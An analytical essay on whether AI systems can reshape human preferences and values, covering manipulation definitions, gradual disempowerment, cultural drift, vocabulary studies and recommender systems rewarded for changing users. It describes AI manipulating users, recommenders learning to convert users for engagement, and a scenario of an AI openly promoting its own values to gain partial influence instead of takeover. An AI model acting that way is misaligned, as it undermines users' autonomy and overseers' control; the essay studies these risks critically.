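# Whether AI can reshape human preferences and whether fixed human values can constrain it

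## What people want, what they value and what it means to change either

Preference change is a shift in what a person would rather have or do. Economists, psychologists and philosophers studied it long before chatbots existed. AI safety researchers now study it too, because chatbots and recommender systems (the software that chooses which posts or videos a user sees) play a part in many of the decisions people make.

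The worry concerns whole societies as well as individuals. People's preferences limit how far a new technology can disrupt a society, because people can refuse to use or buy what they do not want, or vote against it. AI systems that alter those preferences could weaken this limit. The opposing, fixed-nature view is that all people share features of human nature that change slowly and keep societies stable, so no technology could change people's wants very much. Some people add that moral intuitions, the quick sense that something is wrong, can alert people to a harmful change while there is still time to object.

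All of this talk of changing what people want runs several things together, and an ordinary decision is enough to pull them apart.

### One decision, five possible changes

Suppose a nurse in Leeds is offered a better-paid job in Bristol and spends an evening discussing it with a chatbot. She planned to decline, but by bedtime she has accepted. Any of the following might have changed in between.

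- Her choice certainly has. She took a post that she would have turned down that morning, and nothing else need have changed along with it.
- Her opinions may have changed, meaning her views on how things stand or what ought to happen: whether the Bristol hospital is well run, say, or whether the government should subsidise housing for nurses.
- She may have reached a new moral judgement, which is a verdict that an act is right or wrong, or how wrong it is. She used to think it wrong to leave her widowed father on his own, and now thinks it acceptable if she visits every month.
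- Her value priorities may have shifted. A value is a broad goal, such as security or achievement, that guides choices across many situations, and value priorities are the relative weight a person gives to different values at a given moment. She cared about achievement and about her family all along, but achievement now weighs more.
- An inborn drive, such as hunger or the need for company, is the least likely to have moved. If she knows nobody in Bristol she will be lonely there, whatever she concluded on the sofa in Leeds.

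Evidence about one of these is weak evidence about the others. For example, an experimenter who finds that people click on different videos has measured their choices, and would need much more evidence to draw conclusions about their values.

Psychologists describe similar hierarchies. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, sort preferences into four layers: immediate wants, practical goals, commitments tied to identity, and abstract values. They hold that every layer changes, though on very different timescales. Hunger alters what looks attractive within hours. For abstract values, they cite survey research by the political scientist Ronald Inglehart, who argued that people form their core values under the conditions of their early lives, so a society's values change slowly, as one generation replaces another.

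Values can also change without reversing. Ammann (2023), in *Premise one*, distinguishes between replacing, adding and refining a value. The nurse might hold "look after your family" as strongly as before but no longer think it requires living ten minutes away. Ammann does not count compliance as a change in values, so someone who acts against their values at gunpoint has not changed them.

A moral intuition is a moral judgement that comes quickly and without conscious reasoning. If the nurse winced the moment she pictured her father eating alone, that was an intuition. If she decided after an hour's thought that monthly visits would do, she reached that judgement by reasoning, though she may well still wince at the thought of him eating alone. People can overrule an intuition and still have it, which makes intuitions harder to use as an alarm.

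### Why a new choice need not mean a new preference

A preference is a ranking of options that shows in what a person chooses or says they would choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) has much the same core idea, a subjective evaluation that compares one item with another. The comparison is essential. The nurse may like both cities, and her preference is only about which she ranks higher. She cannot strictly prefer Bristol to Leeds and Leeds to Bristol at once, and theorists usually add that rankings should chain together: if she puts Bristol above Leeds and Leeds above Hull, she should put Bristol above Hull. (Real people sometimes break that rule.)

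In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices alone, without reference to mental states. Most economists did not go that far. Under his definition, every changed choice would count as a changed preference, which would leave little to investigate. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) defines a preference as any mental process, conscious or not, that makes a person like or dislike something. That definition includes habits and emotional reactions, which suits the paper's aim of getting several disciplines to work on one subject. Defining a preference as a ranking of options is narrower, but a researcher can record a ranking before and after a conversation.

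Choices depend on beliefs as well as wants. *Choosing for Changing Selves I* illustrates this with the decision to take an umbrella, which depends on how likely rain seems and how much the walker minds getting wet. The same is true of the nurse's choice. Suppose she values staying in Leeds at 5, Bristol with a friendly ward at 10 and Bristol with a miserable ward at 0. If she puts the chance of a friendly ward at 40 per cent, Bristol is worth 0.4 × 10, or 4, and she stays. The chatbot then finds her a good inspection report, and she raises the chance to 70 per cent. Bristol is now worth 7, so she goes. The report has changed her choice and her ranking of the two jobs without changing what she wants from a job.

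Economists have long been tempted to explain away every apparent change of taste. In *De Gustibus* (1977), Stigler and Becker proposed treating tastes as stable even in addiction and fashion, where they seem most obviously to change, and claimed that no other approach was as general or powerful. In *A Model of Non-Informational Preference Change* (2009), Dietrich and List grant that the approach is elegant but doubt that it covers every case. They imagine a businessman who survives a plane crash and gives his life to charity, and a man who loses his racist preferences after making friends with a new neighbour. It would be odd to say that the crash simply taught the businessman some facts.

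Their alternative starts from the idea that any option has many dimensions, but only some of them, the "motivationally salient" dimensions, move a person at a given time. If two axioms hold, the worth of an option is the sum of its values on only the salient dimensions. The invented scores below show how this might look for the nurse.

| | Pay | Nearness to her father | Housing |
|---|---|---|---|
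| Bristol | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| Leeds | 3 | 5 | 3 |

With all three dimensions salient, Leeds wins by 11 to 9. If an evening of talk about salaries and flats leads her to stop weighing the distance to her father, Bristol wins by 8 to 6, even though she still remembers him and knows how long the train takes. Dietrich and List connect their model to what William Riker called heresthetics, a political technique in which a politician gets voters to see an issue along different dimensions. A chatbot could do something similar without stating a falsehood, or even a new fact.

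Anyone who sees only that the nurse accepted the post cannot tell whether the inspection report or a change in priorities led to the decision. Franklin and colleagues cite a formal result showing that observers cannot infer both a person's preferences and how rational the person is from behaviour without making assumptions about what the person ought to do. One practical test is to take the information away. If the inspection report turns out to be a forgery, a nurse who moved because of it should want to go back, but one whose priorities had shifted might not.

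Someone who gives two different answers a week apart may not have changed their preferences, because people partly assemble their preferences when asked about them. Kanwal and Tran cite the finding that people view a medical treatment more favorably when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its death rate, though the odds are identical. The same applies to moral questions. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) distinguishes shifts in moral preference that AI designers should respect, such as those that follow from further deliberation, from randomness in people's answers.

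### Permissible change and manipulation

Nobody objects to every change in preferences. Education largely aims to change them, as does most friendly advice. Franklin and colleagues therefore distinguish between preference change in general, permissible preference change and outright manipulation. They base these distinctions on what people want for their own preferences.

A meta-preference is a preference about one's own preferences, including how one wants them to change. The nurse, for example, may wish she cared less about money. Franklin and colleagues mention people who want to be rid of their racist or sexist instincts. They use a separate term, "preference-change preferences", for views about the process of change. The nurse could be glad to have become more ambitious but angry to learn that flattery caused it. Kanwal and Tran use "meta-preference" more broadly, for limits on how an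 AI system may change a person over time, which includes the process.

Respect for meta-preferences does not settle every case. Franklin and colleagues themselves say that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary preference. It is also not obvious when to ask people whether they endorse a change. One test that Kanwal and Tran propose is that a person should endorse the course of events from where they end up. This raises the reflexivity problem, which is that people judge a change in their preferences using the preferences it gave them.

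There is more guidance on the process of change. Franklin and colleagues draw on the philosopher Ben Colburn, who objects to subliminal influence because it leaves people with preferences whose origin they cannot understand, and on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who considers influence manipulative when it fails to engage a person's capacity for reflective choice. Learning and deliberate work on one's own character pass both tests, while induced addiction fails them. Franklin and colleagues leave the boundary between these cases for later research.

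Manipulation can be defined as influence that bypasses or exploits a person's reasoning, but this is only one of several competing definitions. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) found no consensus definition, even for manipulation between humans, and arranged the proposals along four axes. The first is incentive, or whether a system gains reward during training by changing people. The second is intent, which the paper attributes to a machine when its behaviour makes sense as the outcome of planning towards a goal. The third is covertness, the degree to which people are unaware of the attempt to influence them, and the fourth is harm, or whether the influence leaves them worse off.

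Incentive, intent and harm are each difficult to use as a strict requirement for manipulation. A system may have an incentive to manipulate and never act on it. Some philosophers say a manipulator must intend to manipulate, while others say it is enough to pursue an aim and be reckless about the means. When a country makes organ donation the default and lets people opt out, registrations rise sharply because changing a default takes effort. This bypasses deliberation to some degree, but many people would still consider it good rather than harmful.

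If the nurse's chatbot invents a rival who will take the post at midnight, most definitions will count that as manipulation. Suppose instead that its training rewarded conversations that ended in accepted offers, and that as a result it always opens with the salary. No engineer planned this, everything it tells her is true, and she doesn't know that the order matters. Whether this counts as manipulation depends on how much weight a definition gives to covertness and how much to intent.

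### Values that nobody would want to lose

Some writers on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people want them to, deny that real values change. They define a person's deepest values, or final ends, as the ones that person does not want altered. If the nurse would be content for her view of city life to change with experience, then that view was instrumental, meaning she held it because it served a deeper end, and that end did not change. Defenders of this position can admit that actual people drift and confuse means with ends, and still hold that people should work out what their final ends are and guard them.

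Ammann uses two examples to challenge a closely related view. Someone who likes chocolates and believes there are some in a yellow box will want the box. If they learn that the box is empty, they will lose interest, but it would be silly to say that their values had changed. In the second example, Garry comes to love poetry. One could say that he only ever wanted pleasure, and that poetry, like the box, was a way to get it. Ammann objects that any change can be explained this way by positing some higher value that stayed the same, and that such a theory doesn't help predict whether Garry will take to jazz. Ammann is more willing to accept that some values are more deeply rooted than others, such as not wanting to go hungry compared with a taste for particular foods, provided that "deep" means unlikely to change rather than unable to change.

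That seems right as an explanation. The definitional view still has some use as advice, since it is reasonable to ask which commitments one would hate to lose before spending a year talking with a persuasive machine. But it gives little reason to expect society to stay stable. If thousands of nurses leave Leeds, the wards there will be short of staff whether or not the nurses' final ends have changed. Changes in how people vote and what they buy also affect society whether or not their final ends change.

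### How researchers express the size of a change

Experiments on influence often report an effect size called d, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores scatter around the average. Suppose researchers recruit 200 people with job offers in other cities and randomly pick half of them to discuss the decision with a chatbot. Everyone then rates the importance of career success from 0 to 100. The chatbot group averages 56 and the other group 50. The standard deviation is 20 in both groups, so d is 6 divided by 20, or 0.3.

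Researchers usually call a d of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If the scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.3 means that about 62 per cent of the chatbot group score above the other group's average, compared with 50 per cent if the chatbot had no effect. The spread of scores affects d as much as the gap between the averages does, so the same six-point gap would have given a d of 0.6 if the standard deviation had been 10.

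An average gap of six points can mean that everyone moved a little or that one person in ten moved by sixty points, and d alone does not show which happened. It also does not show how long the change lasts. An effect of d = 0.3 measured five minutes after the conversation may have disappeared by the time people act on the new preference, for example by moving house.

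## The argument that AI could weaken resistance to its own effects

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how people could lose influence over the economy, the state and culture without any AI system seizing power. This change would be larger and slower than what an experiment can show, such as a chatbot moving a few hundred people by some fraction of a standard deviation. Kulveit and colleagues think the economy, the state and culture serve people tolerably well today because people steer them on purpose, by voting or by choosing what to buy, and because all three need people's labour and cooperation. A government that depends on taxpayers and soldiers, for example, has to keep them reasonably content. AI that did people's work instead would weaken both kinds of influence.

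Culture matters especially here, because people will only defend their place in the economy or the state if they still want to.

### Why ideas have needed people

Kulveit and colleagues count beliefs, practices, values, art and media as culture, and they describe it in evolutionary terms. In cultural evolution, ideas and practices spread, survive or disappear as people copy, alter and drop them. The people who carry an idea are its hosts. A recipe spreads because its hosts enjoy the dish, so it does them some good. A chain letter exploits its hosts by frightening them into copying it. Both need hosts to spread.

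This dependence limits how much harm an idea can do. The most destructive ideas have tended to disappear along with the communities that held them. A sect that teaches its members to refuse medicine and give away their food may win converts for a while, but as members die or leave, fewer people remain to preach, and neighbouring communities that use medicine and keep enough food will outlast it.

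The need for people to pass ideas on is a weak safeguard against harmful ones, as Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge. It only rules out ideas so harmful that too few people remain to spread them. An idea can make people miserable for centuries without destroying their community, and ideologies have driven people to genocide in societies that ran entirely on human labour. People also guide culture deliberately, through schools, criticism and the moderation of what others publish, but this second safeguard is imperfect too.

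Culture shapes what people want, which makes it hard to say whether a cultural change harms them. The modern Western ideal of individual freedom, for example, would have seemed wrong or incomprehensible to many earlier societies. Kulveit and colleagues reply that one can still ask how a cultural pattern affects people's welfare. That seems right, but only if some of what counts as welfare stays the same when the culture changes, such as having enough to eat, good health and company.

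### What changes when AI makes and spreads culture

Printing presses, cameras and web analytics changed culture, but people still had to write the books, point the cameras and decide how to use the data. An AI system can write a song, choose who hears it and discuss it afterwards. Kulveit and colleagues think AI is the first technology that could gradually replace people in all these roles.

If it did, ideas that AI systems can easily understand and pass on would be more likely to survive, whether or not they benefited people. The paper's early example is Sydney, a moody, defensive and sometimes manipulative character that appeared in Microsoft's Bing Chat in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text entered the training data of later models. Llama 3.1 405B, a model from a different company, readily behaves in a similar way after a few lines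 of prompting.

Sydney illustrates how a pattern can pass from one model to another through published text. It is a poor example of culture without human hosts, though, because people found the character fascinating and posted the text themselves. People also noticed the problem, and AI companies now usually adjust their public models to keep the character from appearing. Kulveit and colleagues themselves call the actual harm small.

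Faster cultural change is a separate worry, and it would remain even if human tastes still decided what spread. Websites already show different versions of a page to different visitors and keep the one that holds their attention. AI could search in the same way for the stories, conspiracy theories and political slogans that best exploit people's biases. Societies need time to learn which novelties are dangerous, and new dangers could arrive faster than people learn to deal with them. Kulveit and colleagues call this learned wariness cultural "antibodies", and point to junk email and social media addiction as dangers that people recognised only slowly.

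All of this could happen without anyone forcing AI on people. Most people cannot get unlimited patience and affection from their friends, but an AI companion can supply a version of both. Once enough conversation and entertainment pass through AI systems, anyone who avoids them will miss part of social life.

In the milder outcome the paper describes, human culture flourishes but has less influence. The paper compares this to Indigenous cultures in North America, whose artists use modern tools to make and share more work than before, while the cultures remain marginal within modern states. In the worse outcome, AI systems sustain an ideology after it has ruined the people who believed in it, so their ruin no longer limits the harm the ideology can do.

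Kulveit and colleagues argue that people may fail to stop AI from replacing them even if they notice it happening. In their account, companies that profit from replacing people would spend some of the profit on influencing politicians and public opinion, which would help them replace more people.

### The reflexivity problem

A more troubling possibility is that people would not mind. Sahoo (2026), in *Memetic Capture*, a paper for a workshop at a machine learning conference, argues that cultural change differs from losing a job or a vote because it alters the wants that people would use to judge it. This is the reflexivity problem on the scale of a society. In steps, the argument goes like this:

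1. People resist a change only when they feel it as a loss or a threat.
2. Whether they feel it as a loss depends on what they want and value at the time.
3. Culture forms what people want and value.
4. AI systems can gradually change a culture.
5. As the culture changes, people's standards change with it, closely enough that no step along the way feels like a loss.
6. So people may never resist, however far the change takes them from what they once wanted or from what is good for them.

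If the conclusion holds, public consultations, boycotts and elections offer little protection, because they only work when people object.

The argument depends mostly on premise 5, that standards keep pace with the change. The other premises are easier to accept, but premise 1 leaves out people whose meta-preferences lead them to resist a change before they feel any loss, even when they know they would enjoy it. Many people refuse to try an addictive drug for this reason.

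Premise 5 fails if some wants do not change. If AI companions replaced friends and people were still lonely, they would have a reason to object, whatever their culture had come to think about friendship. This is the fixed-nature view applied to a single want. The premise also fails if some people's wants change less than others'. Grandparents, foreigners and people who never took to the new products would still hold the earlier standards, and old books and letters would still record them. Any of these could prompt an objection.

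Sahoo builds premise 5 into his definition of "memetic capture" more than he argues for it. The term means a process in which AI displaces people from making, choosing and contesting culture, and people can no longer recognise that this has happened. It is an open question whether any real process fits this definition. His evidence that something like it has begun is social media, which he blames for radicalising politics, shifting elections and eroding trust in institutions. He cites a 2014 book chapter, which is too early to document most of this. If he is right about the damage, social media is also an odd example of a change people cannot recognise, since they have complained about it for years.

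A change for the better can be just as hard to feel as a loss. Someone who has shed a racial prejudice does not miss it. Contentment afterwards is what one would expect from good changes and from bad ones, so it is weak evidence either way. (Research on recommender systems, in the next section, has a formal version of the question of which self should judge.)

### Conditioners, and machines that persuade in the open

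C. S. Lewis raised a similar worry in *The Abolition of Man* (1943). He imagined a generation with enough command of psychology and eugenics to decide what all later generations would value, and he called the few people in charge the conditioners. Parents and teachers had always shaped the young, but Lewis thought they did so under a moral law that bound them too, which he called the Tao. In his view, a Roman father who told his son that it was noble to die for his country was passing on his own belief, whereas a father who said so only because patriotic sons were useful would be treating the boy as a poultry-keeper treats chicks.

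Lewis's conditioners would shape people as a poultry-keeper raises birds. They might wonder whether they had a duty to preserve people's sense of duty, but they would know that they could rewrite that sense at will in themselves and others. "Duty itself is up for trial," Lewis wrote, and "it cannot also be the judge." He describes a difficulty for the people who do the shaping. Sahoo's argument concerns everyone else, and it needs no conditioners because the drift can happen without anyone intending it.

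The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses Lewis in his essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI* (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do whatever people can). He finds the book instructive but often sloppy. He replies to the remark about duty that people can judge their values by the values they already have. Someone who loves joy can refuse an offer to make them love cruelty instead, because accepting would lead to a crueller world, which they do not want. There is no neutral judge of that choice, but the person is not confused in refusing.

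This is a good answer for someone who faces the whole choice in advance. It helps less with gradual drift, where nobody is ever asked to make that choice and each step looks small to people who have already taken the previous one.

Carlsmith also denies that shaping other people's values has to be tyranny. He distinguishes creating a person who will love joy from forcibly altering the mind of someone who loves something else. Cultural change does not fit neatly into either category, partly because young children have few settled values to respect, and whoever raises them has to instill some. Carlsmith does not offer a full theory for adults, but he thinks it matters whether they actively consented, understood what they were agreeing to and were free to refuse. He also cares about the method. He is happy for others to try to change his moral views with thought experiments, but not at all happy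 for them to adjust his neurons. Ordinary chatbot use does badly on consent, because someone who asks for help with a cover letter has not agreed to have their values shaped.

Grace (2024), in *Partial value takeover without world takeover*, suggests that an AI with unusual values could simply promote them, rather than hide them until it is strong enough to take over, as many researchers who worry about AI imagine. People's surface tastes have shifted before, for instance between opera and rock music. A system that talks to billions of people a day could argue for its values, or hint that the elite already hold them. In Grace's deliberately silly example, an AI that wants red vertical stripes near the letter X could design a flag with that pattern and attach it to a popular cause.

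Grace adds that a small share of influence may be as good a bet as a small chance of total control, since control of 1 per cent of the world might bring control of 1 per cent of the future. She says she has not thought all this through, and allows that people's deep values may be the same everywhere and that the results might do no harm. She also points out that open promotion is easier to spot than a hidden plot, which gives people a better chance to resist. That advantage shrinks if the system assumes its values in every conversation without ever stating them.

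### ChatGPT's favourite words in human speech

Direct evidence that chatbots feed back into culture comes mostly from vocabulary. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) first listed words that ChatGPT overuses by having OpenAI's models polish human-written texts and counting which words the models tended to add. "Delve" was at or near the top, along with "showcase", "boast" and "meticulous".

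An author can paste "delve" into an article without adopting the word, so the researchers turned to speech. The latest version of their study, from July 2026, covers 737,083 hours of podcasts left after they filtered out scripted episodes with software that rates how spontaneous a recording sounds. For each word, they built a comparison from other words that ChatGPT does not favour and whose use had followed the same path before its release in November 2022. They estimate ChatGPT's effect as the gap between the word's use and that of its comparison.

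| Podcasts | Use of "delve" 13–18 months after release | Use in the last six months of data, to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | 44% above comparison | 15% below |
| Education | 32% above | 11% below |
| Business | 31% above | 30% below |
| All categories | 9% above | 35% below |

The rise of "delve" in science and technology podcasts is the best supported of these, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 22 to 63 per cent. Its use in sports podcasts declined slightly over the same period. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favours most, 28 became more common in science and technology podcasts, 13 of them by more than chance would be likely to explain. In *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern in more than 30,000 papers and 1,000 talks from machine learning conferences, where words such as "significant"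 became more frequent in both speech and writing.

Yakura and colleagues ran an experiment to test whether talking to a chatbot is enough to change how a person speaks, which podcasts cannot show. In the experiment, 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. The researchers had secretly instructed it to prefer one of two synonyms, for example "mug" over "cup", with the preferred word assigned at random for each player. After three minutes of arithmetic and pattern puzzles, the players described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58 per cent of the time and the alternative 23 per cent. Only 15 of the 496 had noticed anything about the chatbot's choice of words.

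So AI systems can change a small piece of culture, which supports premise 4, and people can pick something up from a chatbot without realising it. But the study is very weak evidence about values, because a podcaster can switch from "explore" to "delve" without changing her mind about anything. The experiment followed people for only a few minutes, and nobody in it had a stake in the word "cup", so it did not test what happens when an influence conflicts with something a person cares about. Yakura and colleagues leave open whether more consequential ways of thinking could spread in the same way.

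Use of "delve" peaked around the middle of 2024, when the word was already well known as a sign of AI writing. It then dropped below where it would have been without ChatGPT. OpenAI's newer models had also begun to cut the word from texts they edited, so people might have been copying those models. But other words that ChatGPT avoids did not become rarer in speech, which makes it more likely that people dropped "delve" because they did not want to sound like a machine. That is a kind of resistance, but it came after widespread publicity about the word. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" got less publicity, and their use has remained elevated.

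### Whether AI is special

Some critics accept that AI will change what people want and ask why that should be alarming. The economist Robin Hanson's *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025) responds to a book arguing that powerful AI systems will have alien values and kill everyone. He objects that the same argument would apply to human descendants, who will also change in ways nobody can predict. When people tell him that humans are less pliable than AI, he answers that "human culture makes us quite pliable". His post *Old Folks See Culture Change* describes changes he has seen in his lifetime, most of which did not need AI, including steep declines in religion, patriotism and militarism and far more acceptance of gay and transgender people.

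Hanson is probably right that AI is not the only thing that could change human values a great deal. How far values can change is partly a historical question, which the cases of the kibbutz and divided Germany, discussed later, help to answer. But the plasticity of values does not make AI influence any safer. If human nature does not hold values in place, then the need for human hosts and the slow pace of change did more to limit how far they moved, and AI could loosen both limits. Hanson's objection is therefore a problem for the view that AI is uniquely dangerous, but a bigger problem for the view that human nature keeps values fixed.

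Hanson argues that change is also fast without AI, and he doubts that clock time matters. He would rather measure change against how fast the creatures concerned experience events. If those creatures are people, his measure supports the worry about speed, since AI could fit far more cultural change into a human year. He can avoid this conclusion by counting AI systems among the creatures concerned, but many people would resist that. In another post, *fear change*, Hanson himself finds the modern pace of value change hard to justify. A society cannot easily test a new norm on one person, the way a farmer can test a new plough on one field, so bad norms may spread before anyone has tested them.

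### Refusing to buy

In a newspaper column, *The AI economy still depends on human nature*, the economist Daniel Sutter expects consumers to limit the use of AI. He starts from the idea that things are worth what people will give for them, which varies from person to person. Many readers want novels by someone with life experience, and some patients will want a human doctor however good the software gets. Sutter points out that colleges could have replaced lecturers with video recordings forty years ago but did not, because students and parents preferred live lecturers.

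This is a sensible forecast for the near future, and variety does make a uniform drift less likely. But it doesn't resolve the reflexivity problem, because it assumes that consumers' preferences stay fixed while companies adapt to them, which is the point in dispute. Unlike a videotape in 1985, an AI could talk to students every evening and make them fonder of AI. Sutter also concedes that users of free AI services may be the product rather than the customer, which means the company's profit may depend on changing what they do. And refusing to buy from a company only puts pressure on it if the customer has money to spend elsewhere. Consumer spending is around 70 per cent of the American economy, but Kulveit and colleagues point out that most people get their money by working, so they would have less influence as consumers if their labour were no longer needed.

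### Changes that people noticed and reversed

The history of tobacco gives some reason for confidence that people can still resist an influence that shapes their preferences. Tobacco companies spent decades shaping government policy and public attitudes, and smoking became glamorous. It later lost that glamour, and smokers were often sent outdoors. Smokers' tastes had changed, but they still didn't want lung cancer, and doctors could count the deaths it caused.

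One reply is that this took decades, and a faster-changing culture might not allow that much time. Another is that a list of reversals can only include changes that somebody noticed. If Sahoo is right, other changes went unopposed and nobody remembers them as losses. That is a fair point about the evidence, but if someone treats complaints as a sign of harm and silence as a sign of deeper harm, no evidence could prove them wrong. To test the claim, researchers need evidence that does not depend on how people feel afterwards. They can record what people want before they are exposed to an influence, compare them with an unexposed group, and see what happens when the exposure stops. They can also look for harms, like lung cancer, that are unwelcome under almost any set of values.

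### Citizen assemblies as a remedy

Sahoo wants governments to act before people's preferences have shifted. He proposes an index of human influence on culture, which would track how much of what people watch and read is made by people, who decides what gets recommended, how much time people spend with each other rather than with AI, and how diverse AI output is. Citizen assemblies, chosen by lot with guaranteed places for minority cultures, would set the limits and issue binding instructions. Regulators would turn these into legal standards, and an international body would coordinate between countries. New types of AI product would need approval before release.

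The timing is the best part of the idea, since people who have not yet used a product can judge it without its influence. But assembly members would come from the same culture as everyone else, and Sahoo says algorithms have been shaping that culture for years. The assemblies would also meet again every 18 months, so members of a 2036 panel would judge AI companions with the values of people who had grown up with them, and could relax the rules without feeling that they had given anything up.

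Sahoo admits that organised interests could capture an assembly, and that a community might freely choose the very changes he wants to prevent. He sees no clean solution. Kulveit and colleagues warn that a state with the power to protect culture from AI also gains power over how its citizens understand the world.

The index is more promising than the assemblies in one respect, because it would record a fall in the hours people spend together even if nobody minded the loss. It is not fully independent, since the assemblies would choose its weights and warning levels, and Sahoo grants that the human culture it uses as a baseline for diversity could itself become more uniform. Governments could keep a record of the first panel's reasons and require later panels to respond to them, which would at least make a drift in standards visible. Binding later panels to the first one's answers would go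 further, but it would let the people of the 2020s overrule later generations, much as Lewis feared his conditioners would.

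## Recommender systems that gain by changing their users

Most of the software that Sahoo's assemblies would regulate comes from designers who don't plan to change anyone's values. A recommender system can still change its users if its reward counts clicks over a long period and users click more once they have changed.

### How a long-run target rewards influence

Recommenders traditionally tried to predict what a user would click next. For example, a reader who had opened three articles about gardening would be shown a fourth. More recently, companies including YouTube and Meta have worked on recommenders trained with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and repeats the ones that earned the most reward. The reward is usually engagement, such as clicks, added up over many recommendations.

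Suppose a platform makes this switch. Influence can follow in four steps:

1. During training, the program shows users different sequences of posts and records how much they click afterwards.
2. Some sequences change what users like. Franklin and colleagues point out that behaviour often comes before preference, so someone who watches enough of something may acquire a taste for it.
3. Some tastes bring in more clicks than others. The platform may have more posts to suit them, and people with strong or predictable tastes may be easier to keep clicking.
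4. Training therefore favours the sequences that gave people those tastes.

This can happen without the program having any concept of taste, as long as it learns that users with a certain history click a lot. The engineers may not notice, because their measure of success goes up. Many platforms have also stopped relying on users' ratings, which predict behaviour less well than past behaviour does, so someone who regrets clicking on a post has few ways to tell the platform.

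Steps 2 and 3 are claims about people, and either could be false on a given platform. If changed users clicked no more than unchanged ones, training would not favour changing them.

### A decision process with a changeable user

Engineers usually describe this kind of training as a Markov decision process. It has a set of states (in a board game, the positions on the board), a set of actions (the moves), a rule that gives the probability of each next state after each action, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The program looks for a policy, or rule for choosing actions, that earns the highest total reward on average. The number of steps counted in that total is called the horizon.

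A fixed scoring rule, like a board game's, doesn't work if the score stands for what a person wants and actions can change what they want. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) therefore add the person's cognitive state (θ) to the model as a fifth part. It covers everything that affects how the person rates things, including their preferences, beliefs and moods. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, R_θ, and an action can change the outside situation, the cognitive state, or both.

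Different versions of one person can then score the same recommendation differently. The paper calls the problem "normatively ambiguous" if no single policy scores best with every version of the person that the system could bring about.

### Ten articles or ten outrage clips

In a simplified example, a user gets 1 point from a long article and 0.5 from an outrage clip. Seeing one clip permanently changes the user's preferences, so that a clip is then worth 2 points and an article nothing. Real people don't change this easily. The recommender shows one item at each of ten steps.

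If the recommender shows only articles, the user never changes and the total is 10. If it shows only clips, the first earns 0.5 and the other nine earn 2 each, for a total of 18.5. These totals are based on the preferences the user has at each step. One could also score all ten steps by the original preferences or by the later ones.

| Preferences used to judge | Ten articles | Ten clips |
|---|---|---|
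| Those the user has at each step | 10 | 18.5 |
| The original ones | 10 | 5 |
| The later ones | 0 | 20 |

A recommender that maximises total clicks uses the first row, because each click comes from the user as they are at that moment. Its best policy is to show clips from the start, since each article shown before them would lower the total by a point. Clips score lower than articles over one step, 0.5 to 1, but higher over two, 2.5 to 2.

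Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for cases where a person can change from one version to another but not back. If the system can earn a higher long-run average from the changed person than from the unchanged one, changing the person becomes the best policy once the horizon is long enough. In the example above, the averages are 2 and 1. In the paper's own example, Bob hates conspiracy videos, so the system loses 100 points for the first one it shows him. But that video turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who gives 100 points for each one after that. Leaving him alone would earn only 10 points a step, so converting him earns more if the horizon is three steps or longer.

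### Why the numbers cannot choose the judge

Many people will feel that the second row of the table is right and that the system has wronged the user. But suppose the same numbers described someone who gets 1 point from an evening on the sofa and 0.5 from going for a run. A single run then changes their preferences, so that they get 2 points from running and none from the sofa. In this case, it seems better to judge by the later preferences.

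Carroll and colleagues make this point by comparing Bob with Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone while an AI trainer decides whether to nudge her to exercise. When she is tired, Diana does not want nudges, but once she is energised she does, even for times when she will be tired. Her scores are identical to Bob's. If it is right both to protect the original Bob and to nudge Diana, then any rule based only on the scores will get one of the two cases wrong.

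Treating the user's preferences as part of the situation, like the position of a piece on a board, still leaves open which preferences should score each step. The most natural reading is that the current ones do, which amounts to choosing the first row without saying so. The paper also proves that once people have chosen how to score a whole history, they can rewrite the problem as an ordinary Markov decision process. A program can then optimise for that score, but the model doesn't help people decide how to score the history.

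Another weakness of the first row is that it adds the original user's points to the later user's, as if a point meant the same to both. That is reasonable for counting clicks but much more doubtful as a measure of how well the person's life is going, because someone may click twice as often without enjoying it twice as much.

The model's reward functions cannot directly express a meta-preference, such as a wish to become fitter or not to become angrier. Such preferences may be part of what separates Bob from Diana. Carroll and colleagues suggest that letting people rate the changes themselves would capture legitimacy and autonomy better. These ratings would help if the article reader had clear views about being changed, but they would not settle what to do if the clip watcher had opposite views.

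### Eight ways to count changing preferences

The paper compares eight notions of alignment, each with a different rule for whose preferences count. The table applies them to the article reader, assuming that without a recommender this user would keep reading articles.

| Notion | Preferences that count | Shows | Main trouble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The user's at each step | Clips | It pays to turn people into whoever scores highest |
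| Final reward | The user's at the end | Clips | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial reward | The user's at the start | Articles | It can lock in bad preferences, and can still change people |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the user would have had without the system | Articles | It gives up on helping people to develop better preferences, and can still change them |
| Constrained real-time reward | The user's at each step, with no influence on how they develop | Articles | Often only doing nothing is allowed |
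| Myopic reward | The user's now, one step at a time | Articles | Some influence pays at once, and the system is less capable |
| Privileged reward | A set that someone has picked as correct | Depends on the pick | Someone has to pick |
| ParetoUD | Every version of the user has a veto | Articles | Often only doing nothing is allowed |

Real-time reward most closely matches recommenders trained by reinforcement learning. Final reward is more extreme, since a system could put someone through nine miserable steps if the person approved of them in the end. The paper compares final reward to training language models on people's approval of finished answers.

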